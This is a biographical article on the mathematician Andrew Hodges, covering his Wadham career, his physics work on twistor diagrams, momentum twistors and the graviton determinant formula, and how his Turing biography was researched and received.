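# Andrew Hodges: mathematical physicist and biographer of Alan Turing

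## Hodges's career in college records and his own account

Andrew Hodges, born in London in 1949, is a British mathematician and writer. Most readers know him for *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), his biography of the mathematician who set out the principle of the programmable computer. His field is mathematical physics. Since the early 1970s he has worked on twistor theory, Roger Penrose's reformulation of physics, which treats light rays as the basic objects instead of points of space and time. He taught mathematics at Wadham College, Oxford, for three decades.

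### Turing, Penrose and the computable

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who wrote his most important paper in 1936, while a young fellow of King's College, Cambridge. During the Second World War he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking headquarters, where he devised a machine to help break the German Enigma cipher and worked on the naval messages, which were the hardest to break. After the war he designed an electronic computer in detail, then moved to Manchester in 1948. In 1952 a court convicted him over a sexual relationship with another man, and he died two years later.

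In his 1936 paper, Turing took up the German mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether there is a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement has a proof. To answer it, he had to define precisely what a definite method is. He did this with the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a person or device following such a method step by step. The machine reads one square of a paper tape at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and what state it enters next, based on the symbol on that square and the machine's current internal state.

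Something is computable if some Turing machine can work it out. The digits of pi are computable because a finite table of rules can keep producing them indefinitely. Turing proved that no Turing machine can settle every case of Hilbert's question, so that problem is uncomputable.

A universal machine is a Turing machine that can carry out the instructions of any other. It reads the other machine's table of rules from its own tape, in code, like any other data. In his 2016 Strachey Lecture, part of a computer science series at the University of Oxford, Hodges compared a Turing machine to an app and a universal machine to the mobile phone that runs one app after another. Turing's wartime codebreaking machine was in this sense an app and not a computer, because it could carry out only one algorithm.

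The University of Edinburgh's *Honorary graduates 2000 to 2020* lists Penrose, who supervised Hodges's doctorate, as Emeritus Rouse Ball Professor of Mathematics at Oxford. Penrose began the twistor programme, in which Hodges did his research, and drew a number of younger mathematicians into it. He is also an emeritus fellow of Wadham, the college where Hodges taught.

### From Cambridge to Wadham

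The evidence for Hodges's career before 1986 is mostly his own memory. He told the mathematics blog laughmaths that he was an undergraduate at Cambridge in 1969 and came across Turing machines there while reading mathematics outside the syllabus. He did not name his college or give the year he graduated. His two Oxford profiles include nothing about his education except the letters PhD, so his own account is the only evidence that he studied at Cambridge. There is no particular reason to doubt it, and accounts that name only his London doctorate leave out his first university.

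Hodges took up twistors in 1972, according to Penguin's author note, *Andrew Hodges*. Birkbeck, a college of the University of London, awarded him the doctorate in 1975 for a thesis on how twistor theory describes mass. Penrose taught in London before he took his Oxford chair, which may explain why Hodges has a London degree despite his close ties to Oxford. The mathematician Nick Woodhouse took a similar path, coming under Penrose's influence as a graduate student in London and following him to Oxford in 1976, according to Wadham College's *Nick Woodhouse*.

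By 1977 Hodges was a postdoctoral researcher working with Penrose. Over the next six years he fitted the Turing biography around his research, which he told laughmaths took him off his "normal trajectory". By his account, an advanced fellowship from the Science and Engineering Research Council, then the main public funder of university science in Britain, brought him back in 1985. It "really established me in Oxford", he said, "where I have been ever since". The 1985 date also comes from Hodges, and it fits closely with the first date in the college's account, 1986, when he began teaching at Wadham.

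From this point the institutional record takes over. Wadham College's *Andrew Hodges*, his profile on the college website, has the following dates:

- 1986: he begins teaching mathematics at Wadham
- 2007: the college elects him a Fellow
- 2011: the college appoints him Dean
- 2012: he becomes a Senior Research Fellow in the Mathematical Institute, the university's mathematics department
- October 2016: he becomes an Emeritus Fellow

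At Oxford, the university lectures and examines, while the colleges teach undergraduates in very small groups. A tutorial fellow is responsible for a subject within a college. The fellow gives tutorials, arranges teaching by colleagues, helps choose among applicants and, as a member of the college's governing body, helps run it. Hodges did a great deal of this teaching in pure and applied mathematics, both for Wadham's students and in classes that several colleges shared. He also lectured for the university on classical mechanics and the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics used to find the curve or path that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible.

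It is less clear whether "tutorial fellow" was ever his formal title. The biographical details he supplied for the Strachey Lecture describe him as a long-time fellow and tutor in mathematics. However, the fellows' list in Wadham College's *Gazette 2015* (2015) gives his title as "Fellow by Special Election in Mathematics", while several colleagues on the same list have "Tutor" in their titles. Colleges generally use special election for people they choose individually, outside the standard posts. By then he had taught at Wadham for almost thirty years, the first twenty-one of them before his election as a Fellow, so "fellow and tutor" fairly describes his work, if not his formal post.

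A dean at an Oxford college is normally a fellow who handles student conduct and discipline for a few years, alongside academic work. Hodges was no longer dean by 2015, when the astrophysicist Martin Bureau held the office. An emeritus fellow is a retired fellow who keeps the title and a place in college life, but has no duty to teach and usually no vote in how the college is run.

### *With Downcast Gays* and *One to Nine*

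As a student in London, Hodges joined the Gay Liberation Front, which urged gay people to live openly instead of asking quietly for tolerance. His first publication of any length was a pamphlet written with the artist David Hutter, *With Downcast Gays: Aspects of Homosexual Self-Oppression* (1974). An archive catalogue entry for the first edition identifies both men as former members of the Front's Counter-Psychiatry Group. *With Downcast Gays* continues from that group's earlier pamphlet, *Psychiatry and the Homosexual*.

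Hodges and his co-author wrote *With Downcast Gays* between April 1973 and April 1974, as he recalls in a preface to the web edition. They published it themselves as Pomegranate Press and launched it in May 1974 at the Campaign for Homosexual Equality conference in Great Malvern. The first 3,000 copies sold at 20p each, and a reprint followed in April 1975. Some bibliographies give the date as 1977, which is when Pink Triangle Press in Toronto published the Canadian edition.

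Their subject was self-oppression, an idea they took from the Front's 1971 manifesto. Gay people oppress themselves when they absorb society's low opinion of them and enforce it on themselves and each other. They argued, for example, that a gay man who seeks acceptance by keeping his distance from effeminate men supports a definition of manhood that excludes him too. They pointed out that the most conspicuous gay men and lesbians had borne the worst of the hostility long before the law changed, when more discreet people had no platform. They made the same criticism of lesbians who explain that men are too selfish to live with, since this offers an excuse for something that needs none. Their remedy was to come out. Calgary Gay History's *With Downcast Gays Anniversary* (2024), which marked the pamphlet's fiftieth year, summarizes the pamphlet as a call to fight for pride and self-respect,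 with self-disclosure as an essential part.

Hodges puts the self-published pamphlet's total at about 12,000 copies, roughly half of them in North America, with translations into French and German. His figure may be a little low, since Calgary Gay History reports that the first Toronto edition sold out its 6,000 copies in under two years and that a second edition followed in 1979. The pamphlet went out of print around 1981, and Hodges put the text on the web in 1995. In 1999 about two-thirds of it appeared in the *Columbia Reader in Lesbian and Gay Studies*, a large American anthology, which is decent evidence that scholars in the field still thought it worth reading. Hodges counts the experience of writing it among his reasons for turning to Turing in 1977.

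*One to Nine: The Inner Life of Numbers* (2007) is Hodges's only mathematics book for general readers, with a chapter for each of the nine numbers. His faculty page at the Oxford Mathematical Institute lists it with three books on Turing: the 1983 biography, the short book *Turing* (1997), and *The Once and Future Turing* (2016), a collection he co-edited. Zeno Agency, which represents him, reported several translations of *One to Nine*. Also in 2007, Wadham elected him a Fellow, and he published two papers in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* with C. V. Sukumar, a physicist at the same college. One of the papers connects permutations and some classical number sequences with the algebra of quantum theory.

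### Honours

Three honours can be confirmed, though not all by the same kind of evidence. The earliest is the Premio Giovanni Comisso, an Italian literary prize, for which the source is Hodges's own account. In *Alan Turing*, his web notes on the biography, he says he received it in 1992 and mentions it alongside the book's Italian translation.

For the honorary Doctor of Science from the University of Edinburgh the awarding body's own lists survive, and they correct Hodges on the date. When Michael Wooldridge, then head of Oxford's computer science department, introduced him at the Strachey Lecture in autumn 2016, he read out details that Hodges had given him, including an Edinburgh degree "in June last year". That would be June 2015. But Hodges is missing from the University of Edinburgh's *Honorary graduates 2014/15*, which runs to the end of July 2015. His name is in the University of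 Edinburgh's *Honorary graduates 2015/16*, with the description "Mathematician and author". The award therefore falls between 1 August 2015 and 31 July 2016. June 2016 would fit, if somebody slipped by a year. (Anyone searching Edinburgh's longer list for 2000 to 2020 should know that he is there as "Dr Philip Hodges".)

He also shared the 2015 Scripter Award, which the University of Southern California's libraries give for the best screen adaptation of a written work. USC Libraries' *Past Scripter Awards* lists Hodges as author and Graham Moore as screenwriter for *The Imitation Game*, the 2014 film about Turing. TheWrap's report at the time, *‘The Imitation Game’ Wins Scripter Award for Adapted Screenplay*, also names both men as winners. Moore alone won the Academy Award for the same script. All three of these honours recognise Hodges at least partly as a writer, and neither of his Oxford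 profiles lists any prizes.

### His present position

Hodges is now an Emeritus Fellow of Wadham. He also has emeritus status at the university, with the title of Senior Research Fellow, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Prof. Andrew Hodges*. Both institutions also retain older descriptions of him. Wadham still describes him as tutor for a wide range of courses, a few lines above the date of his retirement, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute still lists him as "Fellow and Tutor in Mathematics". The emeritus title is more reliable because the college dates it to a specific month and year. Publishers' notes vary with their age. Penguin lists him as a Research Fellow of Wadham, while Hachette's *Andrew Hodges* gives the emeritus title.

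Hachette also calls him an active contributor to the mathematics of fundamental physics, but the official publication lists offer little support for this in recent years. The Oxford Mathematical Institute's list dates three papers on particle collisions to between May and August 2013. Wadham College dates the same three to 2009, 2010 and 2011, so the cluster in 2013 reflects the journal's schedule rather than his. Going by the earlier dates, neither list has a physics paper from after 2012. Both lists are selective, and an emeritus fellow has little incentive to keep a departmental web page up to date, so the gap is weak evidence that he has stopped contributing.

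Hodges has continued his work on Turing. In July 2014 the Pet Shop Boys first performed *A Man from the Future*, which has a narrated text drawn from his Turing biography, at the Royal Albert Hall in London, and Hodges joined them on stage. The duo released a new version on 4 October 2026.

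## Research papers on twistors and particle collisions

On the Oxford Mathematical Institute's website, Hodges describes his main work as applying twistor geometry to fundamental physics. The physics papers he lists there all concern scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome.

### Light rays before points

A twistor is a pair (ω, π). Each half is itself a pair of complex numbers, so a twistor amounts to four complex numbers, and multiplying all four by the same number changes nothing in the geometry. The incidence relation ties a twistor to a point x of space and time:

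ω = i x π

Here i is the square root of −1, and x is a two-by-two matrix that contains the point's time t and position (u, v, w). In units where light has speed 1, and apart from a constant factor, the top row of x is t + w and u + iv, and the bottom row is u − iv and t − w.

We can first use the relation to find the points that match a known twistor. If π = (1, 0) and ω = (0, 0), the relation requires t + w = 0 and u − iv = 0. Since u and v are real, both must be zero, which leaves w = −t. These points lie along a light ray that passes through the origin in the negative w direction, and the twistor represents that ray. In general, π fixes the ray's direction and ω fixes where it lies. Some twistors match no real points, only complex ones, and the theory uses these twistors too.

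If x is fixed instead, every choice of π gives an ω, so one space-time point corresponds to a family of twistors, one for each direction in which light can pass through it. Twistor space represents a light ray as a point and a space-time point as a line. If a light ray joins two space-time points, their lines in twistor space meet.

Twistor theory starts from light rays partly because observers moving at different speeds disagree about lengths and times but agree about which events a flash of light can connect. Penrose also hoped that quantum theory would blur the points of space-time and leave the rays sharp. Nobody has shown that nature works this way, but Hodges's main results don't depend on it. They concern amplitudes that standard theory already defines, so physicists can check them using that theory.

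Particles with mass are difficult to describe in twistor theory. A single twistor describes the momentum and angular momentum of a massless particle. A particle with mass travels slower than light, so no single light ray can describe it, and its mass introduces a scale that twistor geometry lacks. Hodges's 1975 thesis addressed this problem. The usual approach is to combine twistors, since two light-like momenta in different directions add up to the momentum of something with mass. The later papers that established his reputation in physics are about massless particles, for which twistors are best suited.

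### Twistor diagrams and the 2005 recursion papers

Physicists normally calculate amplitudes with Feynman diagrams, each of which shows a possible exchange of particles and stands for an integral. Penrose proposed twistor diagrams in about 1970 as the equivalent in twistor space. *Twistor diagram recursion for all gauge-theoretic tree amplitudes* (Hodges, 2005) introduced them by example because they were still "not well known". A black dot means an integral over a twistor Z, and a white dot means an integral over a dual twistor W, which is a plane in twistor space. A wavy line between the dots means that the region of integration has a boundary at W·Z = k, where k is a fixed number.

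Penrose's version had no such number. Hodges introduced it in the 1980s, and it keeps the integrals finite where the usual formulas give infinity, such as when particles move in exactly the same direction. But it requires a small departure from what can be defined in ordinary space-time, and in 2005 Hodges wrote that the full meaning of this departure was not yet clear.

The occasion for the paper was a discovery by Ruth Britto, Freddy Cachazo and Bo Feng, which they proved in 2005 with Edward Witten. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, at "tree level", meaning the leading approximation, in which diagrams have no closed loops. The method runs as follows:

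1. Choose two of the particles and shift some momentum from one to the other, by a complex amount.
2. Pick the shift so that a particle passing between two groups of gluons becomes a genuine massless particle.
3. The large amplitude then splits into a sum of products, each made of two smaller amplitudes joined by that particle.
4. Repeat until only three-particle amplitudes are left.

Hodges showed that joining two smaller amplitudes in this recipe amounts to joining two twistor diagrams by a fixed pattern of lines, so every tree amplitude for gluons has a twistor diagram form. The recipe is not stated in terms of twistors, which some physicists took as a sign that twistors were irrelevant.

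Nine months later, Hodges (2005) removed a restriction on helicity in *Twistor diagrams for all tree amplitudes in gauge theory*. A gluon's helicity is positive or negative depending on whether its spin points along or against its motion, so n gluons have 2ⁿ combinations. The recursion had not allowed one choice of helicities for the starting pair, but Hodges now covered all the combinations with one set of diagrams. For eight gluons there are 42 terms, of which 20 survive when four gluons have positive helicity and four have negative. He borrowed some formulas from N = 4 supersymmetric gauge theory, a more symmetric relative of the theory of gluons, but used them only as mathematics and did not claim that the theory describes nature.

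The main response came from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *The S-Matrix in Twistor Space*, Arkani-Hamed, Cachazo and colleagues (2009) named their own version "Hodges diagrams". They credited him with seeing the link to the recursion "with remarkable intuition" very soon after it appeared, and with computing amplitudes for up to eight particles. The value of a complex integral depends on the region, or contour, over which one integrates, and they noted that nobody had a general rule for choosing it. Hodges had worked around this by starting with a diagram that expressed only the conservation of momentum, then turning it into the amplitude with differential operators, whose effect is the same for any contour.

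Arkani-Hamed and colleagues addressed the contour problem by replacing the complex integrals with real ones, in a hypothetical space-time with two dimensions of time and two of space. Extra lines in their diagrams carry the missing information and pick out at least one correct contour. This makes the integrals precise, but a space-time with two time dimensions has no ordinary cause and effect, and the group left the connection with real space-time open. Hodges objected that year that the method lacked the physical content of scattering as a process that connects past and future.

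### Spurious poles

Nima Arkani-Hamed, the first author of that paper, had also been pressing a different question, which prompted Hodges's next paper. A pole is a place where a formula divides by zero. The poles of the full amplitude have a physical meaning because they occur at momenta where an intermediate particle could exist in its own right. The separate terms produced by the recursion have further poles, called spurious poles, which disappear when the terms are added.

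A toy example (an illustration, not a real amplitude) shows how this happens:

1/(x(x − y)) − 1/(y(x − y)) = −1/(xy)

Both terms on the left grow without limit as x approaches y, but the right-hand side does not. At x = 2 and y = 2.001, the two terms are about −500 and +499.75, and their sum is about −0.25. A computer that keeps too few digits would lose the answer in the subtraction, and a person looking only at the left side would have little idea that the answer is small.

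The simplest nontrivial case has six gluons, three adjacent ones with negative helicity and three with positive. The recursion gives a formula with either two or three terms, depending on the starting pair. *Eliminating spurious poles from gauge-theoretic amplitudes* (Hodges, 2009) gives both formulas, which look nothing alike. They must be equal because they come from the same theory, but proving this directly requires using the conservation of momentum repeatedly, and physicists generally left that to computer algebra. For eight gluons the corresponding identity has 40 terms, and Hodges thought that probably nobody had checked it explicitly.

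### Momentum twistors

His remedy began with new coordinates. The massless particles are put in a fixed order, as gluon calculations allow, and their momenta are drawn as arrows laid end to end. If incoming momenta count as negative, the total is zero, so the arrows form a closed polygon. Each momentum is then the difference between two neighbouring corners, pᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, where the corners are labelled x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on.

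These corners obey the same algebra as points in space-time, though they are not actual points in it. The momentum of a massless particle points along a light ray, so every edge of the polygon has a twistor, called the particle's momentum twistor.

The gain comes from working backwards. Choose n twistors, with no condition linking them beyond avoiding a few degenerate arrangements. The line through the first and second gives one corner of a polygon, the line through the second and third gives the next, and so on round to the line through the last and the first. Neighbouring lines share a twistor, so each edge is automatically light-like. When one adds up the momenta,

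(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x₀ − xₙ₋₁) = 0,

every corner appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Momentum conservation, which the older notation imposes as four extra equations, now holds whatever the twistors are.

Hodges proved that the translation also works in the other direction for four or more particles, and that it is unique except that the whole polygon can be shifted. He wrote that the new coordinates make the algebra much simpler, though anything done with them could in principle be done with the old ones. They also require the particles to have an order, which they have in gluon calculations but not in gravity.

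### One shape cut in different ways

In momentum twistors, each term of the two-term formula for six gluons is the volume of a tetrahedron, apart from a factor that both terms share. The volumes are complex numbers, but ordinary solid geometry is an accurate way to picture them.

A tetrahedron with one corner sliced off has five faces, nine edges and six corners. One way to find its volume is to take the volume of the whole tetrahedron and subtract that of the small one that was cut away. Both tetrahedra have the missing corner as a vertex, so if that corner moves off to infinity, both volumes become infinite, although the volume of the solid between them stays finite. The spurious pole is this infinity in the two separate volumes, which comes from a corner that the remaining solid doesn't have.

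The same solid also divides into three tetrahedra, whose volumes are the terms of the three-term formula. The two formulas agree because both give the volume of the same solid, and treating the amplitude as the volume of the undivided solid avoids the spurious poles. Hodges extended the argument to any number of gluons when the three negative helicities are neighbours. For other arrangements of three negative helicities, he described a four-dimensional shape with a corner for each physical pole, nine of them for six gluons, but left out some details. The method did not yet cover amplitudes with more negative helicities.

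He then joined the Princeton group for a sequel, *A Note on Polytopes for Scattering Amplitudes* (Arkani-Hamed, Bourjaily and colleagues, 2010), which defined the four-dimensional shape without relying on the recursion. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. The paper illustrates the idea with the area of a polygon. The recursion is like extending the polygon's sides until they meet outside it, then adding and subtracting triangles to get the area. Another way to find the area is to cut up the polygon from the corners it already has.

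Applied to gluons, the second method gave new formulas in which every term has only physical poles. These are longer than the recursion's formulas, with n(2n − 9) terms for n gluons instead of (n − 3)(n − 4)/2, or 110 instead of 21 for ten gluons. The five authors were surprised that such formulas existed at all, since the recursion's compactness had seemed inseparable from its spurious poles. They found a similar picture for one simple class of amplitudes with a loop, and suspected that the idea would extend to all amplitudes, but had not managed to extend it that far.

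Two of them did so three years later, in *The Amplituhedron* (Arkani-Hamed and Trnka, 2013). They traced the idea to Hodges's "remarkable observation" that an amplitude could be the volume of a polytope. They explained that it had stalled because nobody knew where the polytope came from or how to generalise it. Their solution starts from a triangle, in which every interior point is a weighted average of the three corners, with positive weights. They extended this notion of "inside" to polygons and then to spaces whose elements are planes instead of points. The result, the amplituhedron, is a flat-sided polytope in the case Hodges had solved and has curved sides beyond that case. They define it using momentum twistors.

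The same paper essentially equates his older diagrams with the "on-shell diagrams" that physicists had by then connected to a well-studied area of geometry. Arkani-Hamed and Trnka considered these building blocks completely understood. This is a stronger answer to the contour problem than the two-time integrals of 2009.

The amplituhedron gives only limited support to Penrose's hope that twistors underlie physics. Its definition does not involve space-time, and the rule that particles interact only where they meet follows from that definition. But the theory it describes is N = 4 supersymmetric gauge theory, in a simplified limit that Arkani-Hamed and Trnka call a toy model, and in 2013 the link between the shape and the amplitudes was a conjecture that had passed many checks. Momentum twistors are also different from Penrose's twistors. They describe a polygon of momenta, and Hodges regarded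 the symmetry behind them as secondary and the original twistor diagrams as more fundamental. The success of momentum twistors is good evidence that twistor mathematics suits massless collisions, but it is little evidence about what space-time is made of.

Hodges continued to work in the field and wrote *Positive amplitudes in the amplituhedron* (2015) with Arkani-Hamed and Trnka. Neither of his Oxford publication lists includes this paper. The latest physics papers on those lists appeared in journals in 2013, so the lists make his research seem to end earlier than it did. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites the 2015 paper.

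### The determinant formula for gravity

In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a short formula for the "MHV" amplitudes of gluons, in which two gluons have negative helicity and all the others positive. The formula is a single fraction whose denominator depends on the gluons' cyclic order. Gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, have no such order, so a formula for them must treat them all alike. Before 2012, the standard formula for n gravitons was a sum of (n − 3)! terms.

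In *A simple formula for gravitational MHV amplitudes*, Hodges (2012) replaced the sum with one determinant, a number calculated from a square table by a fixed rule. The formula uses two standard quantities for each pair of gravitons, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij], calculated from their momenta.

1. Make a table with a row and a column for each graviton, and put [ij]/⟨ij⟩ in row i, column j.
2. On the diagonal put the negative of each graviton's "soft factor", which describes how an amplitude changes when one adds a graviton of very low energy.
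3. Strike out any three rows and any three columns, and take the determinant of what is left.
4. Divide by ⟨ij⟩⟨jk⟩⟨ki⟩ for the three struck rows, and by the same product for the three struck columns.

The result is the amplitude, apart from a sign and a factor for the two negative helicities. One strikes out three rows and three columns because momentum conservation imposes three linear relations on the rows, which make the determinant of the full table zero. Because of the same relations, the answer doesn't depend on which rows and columns one strikes out, so the formula treats all gravitons alike.

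The diagonal was the hardest part to work out. A year earlier, Hodges's shortest formula for seven gravitons had five terms. When he put them over a common denominator, four merged into a soft factor, which suggested what belonged on the diagonal. He then proved the general formula by showing that it satisfies the recursion that builds each amplitude from the amplitude with one fewer graviton. He credited Arkani-Hamed with constantly stressing the importance of soft factors.

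Computing the determinant of an n-by-n table takes roughly n³ steps. For 20 gravitons, the older sum has about 360 trillion terms, while the determinant of the remaining 17-by-17 table needs a few thousand operations.

Other physicists quickly took up Hodges's formula. *A simpler prescription for MHV graviton tree amplitudes in superstring theory* (2013) calls it "the best formula so far", and *Evidence for a New Soft Graviton Theorem* (2014) uses it as the preferred form of these amplitudes because it makes the behaviour of low-energy gravitons easy to see. According to *Towards the Gravituhedron* (2020), the formula also helped theorists build a twistor string theory for supergravity. That paper searches for a gravitational equivalent of the amplituhedron and describes the formula's geometric origin as "still a mystery". *Twistor sigma models for quaternionic geometry and graviton scattering*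 (2021) has since derived the formula from twistor geometry, which explains it without providing a shape whose volume is the amplitude.

The formula's main limit is that it covers only MHV amplitudes. *Gravity Amplitudes From Double Bonus Relations* (2023) notes this and constructs the others by a different method. For MHV amplitudes, the formula is now standard. *Collinear Corrections to the Cachazo-Strominger Soft Theorem* (2025) uses another expression for the same amplitudes and justifies it by proving that it matches Hodges's. *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an Lw₁₊∞ Ward Identity* (2025) derives a new recursion from the determinant, and *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (2026) presents Hodges's formula as gravity's counterpart to the Parke-Taylor formula.

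## How the Turing biography was researched and received

Hodges began work on *Alan Turing: The Enigma* in February 1977 and published it in the autumn of 1983. Specialists already knew Turing's name. Mathematicians used the Turing machine, computer scientists had awarded a prize in his name since the 1960s, and his 1950 paper on machine intelligence had many readers. But the general public had barely heard of him. British obituaries in 1954 had left out his trial. Hodges later wrote that it was "no more mentionable" in them than it would have been in Russia.

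### Three routes to Turing

In an interview that Laughmaths serialised in 2012, Hodges said he first learned of Turing as an undergraduate, when he read about Turing machines. In 1972 and 1973, he met people in the gay liberation movement who had known Turing personally and who told him about the prosecution. In the mid-1970s, books began to leak what Bletchley Park had done, and a BBC programme explained how the codebreakers had beaten Enigma. The programme mentioned Turing only as someone who was there, but Hodges gathered from his own contacts that Turing had been the most important scientific figure in the effort.

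Hodges told the SpyCast podcast in 2024 that this last discovery came in 1977 and was what really got him started. In Point of Inquiry's *Deciphering Alan Turing, with Andrew Hodges* (2014), he said that very few people at the time knew about the logic, the trial and the codebreaking together, and that somebody had to combine them. An article would not have been enough, because the connections were still hidden and he would have had to establish each one from scratch.

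### The research, 1977 to 1983

Much of the evidence was in people's memories. Robin Gandy, a logician who had been Turing's student and close friend, gave Hodges many long interviews. James Atkins, who had studied mathematics alongside Turing and was his first lover, described a 1937 conversation that later shaped Hodges's view of how Turing died. Hodges has said that Turing's friends and colleagues still felt great goodwill towards Turing, and that some of it extended to him as the biographer. He combined their recollections with letters, memos and other papers, including Turing's correspondence with a school friend who died young. For the wartime background he could also draw on F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence.

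The interviews were difficult because former codebreakers had kept their work secret for thirty years, and many of Turing's generation preferred not to mention his prosecution for homosexual acts. Hodges also had to learn a good deal of science outside his own field.

Hodges found it helpful to write a biography instead of a history because he could follow one person's vision without covering everything else happening at the time, and could keep reminding himself that Turing never knew what was going to happen next. That reminder guards against the common modern mistake of reading the universal machine of 1936 as a plan for a computer. Turing introduced it to answer a question in logic. Asked about this in 2014, Hodges said he thought Turing might already have been wondering whether one could build such a machine, but that Turing wrote nothing down about it.

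*Jailbreaking Thought*, a review of the centenary edition in the Los Angeles Review of Books, called it fortunate that Hodges researched the biography while so many of Turing's acquaintances were alive. Nobody could repeat his interviews with them now, so later writers depend on what he chose to ask and record.

### What Hodges argues in the book

Hodges treats Turing's science, his war work and his sexuality as parts of one story. He traces the science from logic to hardware. After defining the concept of a definite method in 1936, Turing began to think about what such a method could do with codes, and at Princeton in 1937 he built part of a cipher machine from electrical components. In 1938 he approached the government's codebreaking department, which badly needed a mathematician. During the war he learned what electronics could do and how much work a machine could take over, given the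 right instructions. In 1945 he combined this experience with his idea of the universal machine to design a computer.

Hodges thinks Turing's individual contribution mattered more to breaking the naval Enigma than to the invention of the computer. The American mathematician John von Neumann reached much the same idea of a computer in 1945, and nobody knows how much he took from Turing's earlier work. Hodges told Point of Inquiry that the idea would probably have appeared soon in any case. But the codebreakers working on the naval Enigma had only months or weeks and could not wait for someone else to think of the answer, so he argued that Turing's work in 1939 and 1940 may have been decisive.

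Hodges's accounts of Turing's personal life and his science come together after the war, in what he sees as a tragic conflict. Turing wanted intellectual and sexual freedom, but he had also freely chosen to work for the state at the highest level of secrecy, and he continued to advise its codebreakers from 1948 to 1952. After his conviction in 1952, officials saw him as a security risk, at a tense time in the Cold War and just when he was looking for sexual freedom on holidays abroad. How far they restricted his movements was one of the questions Hodges had to leave open.

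### Editions and reviews

The first British edition, from Burnett Books with Hutchinson, ran to 587 pages and cost £18. Simon & Schuster published the book in the United States. A British paperback followed, titled *Alan Turing: The Enigma of Intelligence*, without photographs. Further editions appeared in 1992, 2000, 2012 and 2014, and Hodges's website lists ten foreign editions, from Italian to Korean.

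Two early reviewers could check the wartime chapters against their own memories. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during and after the war, called the book "a first-class contribution to history" in *Nature*. Donald Michie, another Bletchley codebreaker, reviewed it for *New Scientist* under the headline "A loner, a misfit, a genius". Hodges saw Turing somewhat differently, telling Laughmaths that much of what people found odd in him is normal in anyone who concentrates deeply, and that Turing lived much as people did twenty years later.

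In the United States, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought the book much of its early attention. He said in the *New York Times Book Review* that it was hard to imagine a warmer or more thoughtful biography, and his essay later became the book's foreword.

Ray Monk, the biographer of Wittgenstein, gave the fullest reasons for admiring the biography. He wrote in the *Guardian* in 1997 that Hodges had connected a scientist's work with his life in a way hardly anyone had tried before. As a mathematician, Hodges could follow the logic and the codebreaking, and as a gay man he could write about the prosecution with empathy and proper anger. Monk also praised his restraint in never claiming that events in Turing's life explained the greatness of his ideas. The book inspired Monk to attempt something similar with Wittgenstein.

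These extracts come from a page of reviews on Hodges's own website, so they probably favour the book. Stuart Hampshire, a philosopher who had worked in British intelligence during the war, gave a more mixed assessment in the London Review of Books. He found the book "continuously readable" and likely to be unforgettable for readers willing to tackle the technical parts, but he thought Hodges's admiration for Turing was at times almost obsessional and noted that Hodges often gave his own opinions on public issues.

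Hampshire did not accept Hodges's argument that post-war security rules had been a great blow to Turing by shutting him out of secret work, since Hodges's own evidence suggested that serving governments was not what Turing cared about most. He also thought nobody could know whether Turing would have made his homosexuality as central to his life as Hodges made it to the book.

The first doubt is partly fair, since a man can lose a consultancy without much regret. But Hodges's case rests on more than the lost work, because officials who worried about what Turing knew could also have watched him or limited his travel. Gandy, who knew Turing far better than either of them, apparently found the political background fanciful, and he and Hodges agreed to disagree.

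Later critics have complained more about how the book is written than about its facts. The Los Angeles reviewer found it "exhaustive, inspiring, and at times tiring". The New Atlantis called Hodges brilliant "if occasionally overzealous" and quoted his account of Turing's conception, in which the first cells "separated head from heart", as an example of portentous writing.

James Sumner, a historian of science, wrote in 2012 that Hodges had apparently left the 1983 text unrevised and put new material into prefaces. The 1992 preface presented newly discovered sources, and the 2012 preface dealt mainly with the effects of the book's success. Sumner observed that calling Turing "a figure in world history" might have seemed grandiose in 1983 but was the mainstream view by 2012, partly thanks to Hodges. Hodges puts later findings on his website.

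### How Turing died

Turing's housekeeper found him dead in bed in June 1954, with a half-eaten apple beside him. He had died of cyanide poisoning, and the coroner's verdict was suicide. His mother always maintained that it was an accident.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, another Turing scholar, argued in 2012 that the inquest had not established suicide. The BBC's *Alan Turing: Inquest's suicide verdict 'not supportable'* (2012) gives his evidence:

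- The police never tested the apple for cyanide, and Turing often left a bedtime apple unfinished.
- He had left a note on his office desk of things to do after the holiday weekend.
- Gandy, who stayed with him the weekend before, thought he seemed happier than usual, and a neighbour remembered a jolly tea party four days before he died.
- The hormone treatment imposed by the court had ended a year earlier.
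- He kept cyanide at home for gold-plating spoons, and he was careless with chemicals.
- The room he used for this smelled strongly of cyanide, and the distribution of the poison in his organs fitted breathing it in better than swallowing it.

Copeland considered an accident equally likely and would have preferred an open verdict. He thought the investigation was too poor to rule out even murder.

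Gandy used to tell people that Hodges had meant to accuse the British secret service of murdering Turing, until Gandy talked him out of it. Hodges called this an oversimplification in a reply that the logician Martin Davis posted to a mailing list, *Turing, Gandy and the British Secret Service* (Davis, 1999). He had raised assassination in 1977 as a question to investigate, and by 1983 had concluded that Turing killed himself. Gandy's argument, essentially that such things do not happen in England, had not decided the matter for him.

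The manner of Turing's death persuaded Hodges that it was a suicide made to look like an accident. Turing's mother had nagged him since childhood about dangerous chemicals and dirty fingernails, so an apparent accident with cyanide would let her believe that his carelessness had killed him. Atkins's recollection that Turing had outlined such a plan in 1937 gave this theory some independent support.

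The two accounts are hard to separate because a suicide staged as an accident would leave much the same traces as an accident. The spoons, the fumes and the carelessness fit either account, as does the to-do list if Turing was hiding his intentions. Hodges's theory is therefore difficult to refute, and much depends on Atkins's memory of a conversation from some forty years earlier. Copeland's medical evidence counts most against the familiar story of the poisoned apple, but it would not rule out Turing deliberately breathing the fumes.

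Copeland also asked a narrower question than Hodges. He asked whether there was proof that Turing intended to kill himself, which a coroner would need, though a biographer may settle for the explanation that best fits the person. Copeland made a good case that nobody has proved suicide. His further claim that an accident is just as likely is weaker, because it requires setting aside what Atkins remembered.

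### "Pryce's Buoy"

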